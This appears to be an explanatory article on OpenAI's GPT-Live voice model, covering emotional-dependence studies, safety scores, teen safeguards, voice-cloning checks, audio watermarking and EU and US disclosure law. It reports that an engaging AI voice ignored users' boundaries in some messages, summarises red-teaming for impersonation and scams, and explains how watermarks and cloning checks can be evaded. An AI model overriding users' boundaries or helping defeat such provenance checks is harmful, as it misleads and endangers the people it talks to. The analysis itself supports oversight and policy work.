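The trial has some weaknesses as a test of whether voice causes dependence. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the analysis would largely miss any difference between voice and text that arose in that week. Adjusting for time spent using ChatGPT could also hide an effect, because a pleasant voice might make people dependent by keeping them talking. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.16 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.35 for text. Still, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's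 *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than text or the neutral voice over the course of the study.

Use was also light. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial can't show how talking to ChatGPT for hours every day affects people.

### The claim about heavy voice users

The Decoder is right that heavy voice users tend to be more dependent on AI than light ones. But the same was true of text users, and the trial by Fang and colleagues did not show that heavy voice users were more emotionally dependent than heavy text users. Voice's small advantages did fade with longer daily use, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than heavy text users.

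The neutral voice did worse among heavy users, which is also hard to reconcile with The Decoder's argument. If a more human manner amplified the risk, one would expect the engaging voice to do worse.

The other study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary ChatGPT use. Its "power users" were people who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 who sent the most Advanced Voice Mode messages. Power users were slightly more likely than randomly chosen users to consider ChatGPT a friend, and their conversations contained more emotional cues. Most power users rarely showed such cues, but a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations.

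Both groups used Advanced Voice Mode, so this comparison can't show that voice creates more dependence than text. It also can't show whether heavy use led people to see ChatGPT as a friend or people who already saw it that way used it more. The Decoder's 2025 article therefore overstated the finding when it reported that heavy users "developed" stronger emotional connections. When Phang and colleagues followed power users over time, emotional cues mostly stayed level or declined, though they increased for a small group.

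In a preliminary analysis of nearly 400,000 conversations, most kinds of emotional cue were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, by contrast, text users showed more emotional cues. The most likely explanation is that people who can choose often pick voice for company and text for practical tasks. Standard voice also produced slightly more emotional cues than the more natural Advanced Voice Mode, although Phang and colleagues suggest that users might not yet have got used to the newer voice.

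GPT-Live could still have a stronger effect. Fang and colleagues found that the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in about 14% of its messages, versus 3% for text, perhaps because it cut people off. GPT-Live seems to interrupt less, and people may grow fonder of a voice that lets them finish. Dolan also mentions a study in which people who worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they saw the AI as humanlike. That study is correlational, but it suggests that a lifelike voice could affect some users more than the average trial participant.

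### What the safety scores mean

Before launch, OpenAI tested how GPT-Live responds to users who show signs of emotional reliance, among other risks. It used two sets of deliberately difficult prompts, one from recordings that users had agreed to share and the other generated from OpenAI's safety policies and turned into synthetic speech. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are presumably the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards.

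| Test | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, real use | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Emotional reliance, synthetic | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Mental health, real use | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Mental health, synthetic | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Self-harm, real use | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Self-harm, synthetic | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

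Emotional reliance was the only category in which GPT-Live-1 scored lower than Advanced Voice Mode on prompts from real use. If the scores are shares of acceptable responses, failures rose from 12% to 18%. OpenAI notes that this change is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show there was no change. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, but with 200 per model, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the change in score would run from a drop of about 13 points to a gain of about 1.

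The drop is a little more worrying because OpenAI built this set of prompts around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally, which should give a new model an advantage.

GPT-Live-1 did much better than its predecessor on synthetic prompts. OpenAI explains that these prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and may include persistent attempts to get an unsafe response. It adds that failures on real prompts can be subtler and less severe. For example, a model could learn to respond well to a synthetic user who says, "I've stopped seeing my friends because you're all I need," but still miss the risk when a real user mentions, forty minutes into a pleasant chat, that they skipped a party and don't really mind.

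Neither set measures how often harm occurs. OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, so a score of 0.82 doesn't mean 18% of emotional conversations go wrong. The tests also can't show whether a warmer voice causes attachment, because they begin with a user who already shows signs of reliance. And OpenAI doesn't mention grading tone, so a sensible answer in an intimate voice might pass.

OpenAI's only estimates of how common emotional reliance is predate GPT-Live. In October 2025, it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. At that rate, the 150 million people who talk to ChatGPT each week would include about 225,000 such users. The true number could be quite different, since the estimate covered text as well as voice and OpenAI said such conversations are difficult to detect.

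### Live checks, teenagers and monitoring

OpenAI responds to these concerns partly with checks that run during the conversation on both what the user says and what the model generates. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call.

These checks seem better suited to emergencies than to gradual dependence. A single sentence can reveal that someone intends to harm themselves, but dependence might develop over a hundred harmless conversations that take the place of talking with friends, without any one of them giving the system a good reason to step in.

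OpenAI also trained GPT-Live to behave appropriately with teenagers. Parents can decide whether their teenager may use ChatGPT Voice, and OpenAI may notify parents with linked accounts if it detects signs of possible self-harm or suicidal intent. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which includes reminders to take breaks. ChatGPT for Teens should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, according to *OpenAI boosts mental health safeguards for teens* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

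In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published by the children's media organisation Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky welcomed these commitments but had not yet been able to test them. They pointed out that teenagers can make ChatGPT friendlier and more enthusiastic, and that a warm voice may affect them emotionally whatever ChatGPT says about itself. They also doubted that parental controls help most families, because many parents don't understand or use them.

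At launch, OpenAI promised to measure and monitor emotional reliance on GPT-Live over the long term. It does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026. The 2025 studies and the October 2025 estimate show that it can collect such data. The most useful results would compare how long people talk to GPT-Live each day with how long they talked to the old voice, and show whether signs of reliance have become more common among those who talk the longest.

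## The concern that people will be deceived about who is speaking

Someone who taps the Voice button in ChatGPT has chosen to talk to a machine, even if they later forget this for a while, as Engadget's reviewer did. But someone who answers the phone or plays a recording that a friend forwarded hasn't made that choice, and may have only the voice to judge by.

In July, GPT-Live was available only inside ChatGPT, so using it to deceive somebody took some effort, such as holding a phone up to a laptop's speaker. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also limit ChatGPT's spoken output to non-commercial use and prohibit users from distributing it as a standalone recording.

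Deception became easier on 10 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to developers with support for phone calls and, for approved customers, custom voices. Yelp already uses the model to answer calls about reservations and food orders, and the model can also place calls. A human caller would need 50 hours to make a thousand three-minute calls. The model's voice would cost $150 for the same calls, at $0.05 a minute, plus the background model and phone charges.

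Developers probably don't need OpenAI's permission for every kind of outgoing call with GPT-Live. OpenAI has to enable outgoing calls for a developer's organisation before GPT-Live can dial a number through its direct phone connection, but developers can also place a call through a phone company and relay the sound to the model with their own software. OpenAI lists the phone-service company Twilio as a partner for both incoming and outgoing calls.

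### Custom voices

Developers can create a voice for GPT-Live without recording anyone, by describing it in writing, for example as a calm, mid-pitched adult with an American accent. OpenAI now offers this to all its developer customers, and each organisation can make up to 100 such voices. Developers may not request a child's voice or an imitation of a named person or fictional character.

Copying a real voice is harder. OpenAI limits this to eligible customers, who have to go through its sales team. The speaker must record a fixed sentence, which in English begins "I am the owner of this voice", and provide a voice sample of up to a minute. OpenAI rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or the two recordings come from different people.

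These checks should stop someone who has only a politician's speeches, which are unlikely to include that sentence. They might not stop someone who first uses another company's software to clone the politician's voice and make it read the sentence. Lavan and colleagues found that human listeners are little help in spotting a good clone, though OpenAI's software may do better. The sales team's vetting is probably the stronger protection.

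Many fraudsters don't need to imitate a particular person's voice. A caller who pretends to work for the victim's bank needs only a pleasant, competent voice, such as one of GPT-Live's built-in voices, because the victim has never met the bank's staff.

### What developers must tell callers

Developers who use a voice made from a description must clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated. OpenAI's service terms also forbid them from deliberately removing its watermark and require them to impose the same rules on their own users.

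The disclosure rules are less clear for GPT-Live's built-in voices. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban fraud, scams, impersonation, and using someone's voice without consent in ways that could confuse people about its authenticity. They contain no general requirement for a voice agent to disclose that it is an AI. However, according to *Text to speech*, OpenAI's developer guide for a different product, the usage policies do require this disclosure. The guide may reflect an older version.

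A human-sounding receptionist that never mentions being an AI might count as "deceit", which the policies also ban, but a developer could reasonably think otherwise. OpenAI's telephone guide doesn't resolve the question. Its sample instructions tell the model to answer a support call or help someone schedule an appointment, and don't mention disclosure. One sample for an older model begins, "You are Alex, a friendly concierge". Sample code has to be short, but developers often copy it, and OpenAI could easily have added a line about disclosure.

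### Training against imitation

A model that takes in and generates speech could in principle answer in any voice it hears, including the user's. OpenAI saw this happen in rare cases while testing GPT-4o, according to that model's system card. In ChatGPT, OpenAI gives GPT-Live a set of predefined voices and adds safeguards to prevent it from imitating a real person.

Before the July launch, testers inside and outside OpenAI tried to make the models misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. Their tests covered impersonation, scams and manipulation, childlike voices, and attempts to identify a speaker. They worked without the extra checks that run during ChatGPT conversations, so they were testing the models' own behaviour. OpenAI reports that the models complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation by default, so it focused on other risks, such as sexual content and emotional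 reliance.

OpenAI says later rounds of testing confirmed that its fixes were robust, but it gives no success rates. The system card predates support for phone calls and custom voices, so these tests are only a partial guide to what developers' voice agents will do.

Scams are a harder problem than impersonation because the model may lack the information to detect that it is being used in one. If a developer instructs it to phone somebody about an unpaid invoice, the conversation might be identical whether the invoice is real or invented.

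### How an audio watermark works

On 31 July 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID, an inaudible watermark from Google DeepMind, to supported audio from ChatGPT and its developer products. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also announced that its public checking tool could now examine audio files and detect the watermark.

The simplest kind of audio watermark is a faint pattern of noise. Digital audio is a long list of numbers, often 24,000 for each second of synthetic speech. Software uses a secret key to generate an equally long list of random-looking +1s and −1s, scales it down until it is inaudible, and adds it to the speech. To detect the pattern, software with the same key multiplies each number in the recording by the matching +1 or −1 and adds up the results. These mostly cancel out in unmarked speech, but in marked speech the watermark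 adds a tiny positive amount to each result, and these amounts accumulate.

Suppose the pattern is a fraction *a* as strong as the speech, and the recording contains *N* numbers. The total then exceeds the typical effect of chance by a factor of about

*a* × √*N*.

If the pattern is 1% as strong as the speech, one second of audio gives a score of 0.01 × √24,000, or about 1.5. Unmarked speech would score that high roughly one time in sixteen, so that is weak evidence that the speech is marked. Ten seconds gives a score of about 4.9, which unmarked speech would reach less than one time in a million.

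SynthID presumably uses a more robust method, so these numbers illustrate the principle, not SynthID's accuracy. They help explain why OpenAI warns that detection may fail on clips that are too short.

### What happens to the watermark on the phone

Traditional telephone audio has only 8,000 numbers per second and can carry only frequencies below 4,000 Hz, while the original audio had 24,000 and could carry frequencies up to 12,000 Hz. If the pattern covers that whole range evenly, the phone line removes two-thirds of it but keeps most of the speech, whose energy is mainly below 4,000 Hz. In the example, the score for ten seconds would fall from 4.9 to about 1.6, and the detector would need a minute and a half of speech to get back to 4.9. A designer could put more of the pattern below 4,000 Hz to give it a better chance of surviving a phone call.

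Re-recording a call by playing it through a speaker into another device adds noise and echo from the room. It also misaligns the recording, because the two devices' clocks run at slightly different speeds. A difference of 50 parts per million shifts the recording by more than one number each second, so the simple detector would soon be multiplying by the wrong +1s and −1s. A better detector can search for the right alignment, but this takes more computation and makes a chance match more likely.

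OpenAI acknowledges that compression, noise, cropping, editing and format conversion can degrade its watermark. The company's help page gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how often the watermark survives an ordinary phone call.

Even a watermark that always survived wouldn't warn anyone during a call, because OpenAI's public tool checks uploaded files, one at a time. Somebody who suspected a caller would have to record the call and upload it, and might already have read out their card number by then. OpenAI also lets developers build the check into their own products, so a phone company could conceivably run it automatically. But the company would have to send its customers' conversations to OpenAI, and many customers would probably object to that more than to occasional AI calls.

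The watermark is more useful afterwards, for instance to a journalist who has received a suspicious recording. If the detection tool finds the signal, the audio came from OpenAI's tools, though the result doesn't show who made it or why. If the detection tool finds nothing, the speaker could be a person, another company's model, or GPT-Live after heavy compression. Fraudsters can avoid the watermark by using a different model, such as the open full-duplex models Moshi and PersonaPlex.

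### Disclosure rules in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that talk with people to design them so that people know from the start that they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only general exception is when this would be obvious to an average person who is reasonably well informed and observant.

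It is probably obvious to somebody who opens ChatGPT that they are talking to an AI, but not to somebody who answers the phone. The more human a voice sounds, the harder it is for a company to rely on this exception.

The provider is whoever puts the system into service under their own name, wherever they are based. If a dental chain builds its own phone agent on GPT-Live-1 and uses it in France, the chain, not OpenAI, presumably has to inform callers.

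Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, lists a spoken statement as one way to comply in a voice conversation. It is not enough for an agent to call itself an "assistant" or for a company to mention AI only in its terms and conditions. An agent acting autonomously must also disclose whom it is acting for, and repeat this at important steps such as authorisations. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, noted that the draft guidelines extended the duty to third parties whom an agent contacts. An AI that phones a restaurant for a customer would therefore have to identify itself to whoever answers.

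The European Commission's guidelines on AI transparency are not binding. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) delayed their application until the translations were ready, but Article 50 itself applied from August. By early November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described the guidelines as adopted and offered them in nearly every EU language.

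Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. Jonniaux (2026), in *AI Act*, told French readers the day before that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would have to "sign" everything they produce. This is slightly too broad, because the Commission exempts source code and some other output.

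ChatGPT Voice probably qualified for the later date because GPT-Live had launched in July, but the developer version may not have. OpenAI added the watermark two days before the August deadline anyway. It later extended watermarks to text in the EU and cited the AI Act as its reason, so the law probably influenced the timing for audio too.

A business that uses somebody else's voice agent may have a separate duty to label deepfakes. The Commission's definition includes simulated people who "can plausibly exist", so an invented human voice might qualify if listeners would mistake it for an authentic one. The business would then need a label that people can hear, because the Commission doesn't accept a hidden watermark for this purpose.

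Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duties on users don't cover purely personal activities, so they would not stop someone from pranking a friend.

### Disclosure rules in the United States

The main federal rule concerns whether a person agreed to receive the call. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) explains that callers using such voices need prior consent, except in emergencies or where an exemption applies. They must also provide identifying information and follow opt-out rules. Breaking these rules can lead to an FCC investigation or a class action covering every call that lacked consent.

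The caller has to identify the entity responsible for the call, according to JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*, which is different from disclosing that the voice is an AI. If a patient has agreed to automated calls from a dentist, a call that says "Hi, this is Anna from Lakeside Dental" and includes the required contact and opt-out details could apparently comply with the ruling without revealing that Anna is software, but the same greeting would not be enough in the EU.

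The table compares the main requirements for a voice agent, including OpenAI's own.

| Rule | When the agent answers a call | When the agent places a call |
|---|---|---|
| EU, duty to inform | Make clear from the start that it is an AI | The same, and disclose on whose behalf it is acting if autonomous |
| EU, duty to mark audio | Include a signal that software can detect | The same |
| US, FCC ruling | No requirement | Have prior consent, identify who is responsible, follow opt-out rules |
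| OpenAI, voices made from a description | Disclose that the speech is AI-generated | The same |

In 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose the use of AI during the call. CallSphere, which sells voice agents, describes the rule as still unsettled in 2026 but advises its customers to disclose anyway.

In the autumn of 2026, the FCC was considering whether to loosen the consent rule for political calls. Swenson (2026), in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, reported that the conservative Club for Growth had requested a waiver allowing political groups to make unsolicited artificial-voice calls to mobile phones. The group argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, explained the National Consumer Law Center's objection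 that the waiver would bring more unwanted calls and could spread deepfakes.

Swenson recalled that in 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice suggested that they skip the primary. That call long predates GPT-Live, and a conversational model could go further by answering a doubtful voter's questions. OpenAI's usage policies ban political campaigning, so even with a waiver, a campaign that followed those policies would have to use another company's model.

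State laws can add further requirements. According to Plainstamp, a guide to disclosure rules, robocall laws in Florida, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania and Washington may impose extra conditions on consent or disclosure. The guide also lists California's bot-disclosure law. As passed in 2018, that law forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It concerns online communication, so it may not cover an ordinary phone call.

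### Whether the voice should sound like a machine

People can forget a spoken notice that a voice is AI, or join the call after the notice is given. In 2025, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed a sign that would last the whole conversation. They suggested that all talking AIs pass their speech through a ring modulator, the effect used for the Daleks' voices in Doctor Who.

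A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a low tone, which splits each frequency into one higher and one lower. With a 50 Hz tone, a voice at 120 Hz with overtones at 240 and 360 Hz becomes a mixture of 70, 170, 190, 290, 310 and 410 Hz. The result sounds metallic because the frequencies have lost the even spacing of a human voice. Much of this effect would still be audible over a phone line, and the listener would need no software to notice it.

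Fraudsters would leave out the metallic effect. Its use by others could even help them, because people who had learned to expect it from every AI might be more inclined to trust a caller without it. Spoken notices have the same weakness. Both measures are better suited to preventing legitimate businesses from misleading their customers than to stopping crime.

OpenAI argues for a humanlike voice on the grounds that working with AI should feel "as fluid and responsive as working with another person". This is a good argument for full-duplex conversation, but a weaker one for human timbre. Reviewers mostly praised GPT-Live's timing, which a ring modulator would leave unchanged, so OpenAI could probably keep much of what they liked with a voice that nobody would mistake for a person's.

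An audible sign would still have drawbacks. Someone practising Korean needs to hear natural pronunciation, and someone who talks to ChatGPT for an hour on a walk may not want to hear a robotic voice. People with hearing loss might find the altered speech harder to follow. A rule covering all synthetic speech would also affect people who have lost their voices and speak through a synthesiser.

Most of these drawbacks would affect people who already know they are using a machine. The case for an audible sign is therefore much stronger for calls to strangers than for ChatGPT Voice. The sign would let people who receive these calls decide whether to talk to a machine, which they could not do if a convincing voice led them to think the caller was human. Some would probably hang up, and businesses might object to that.
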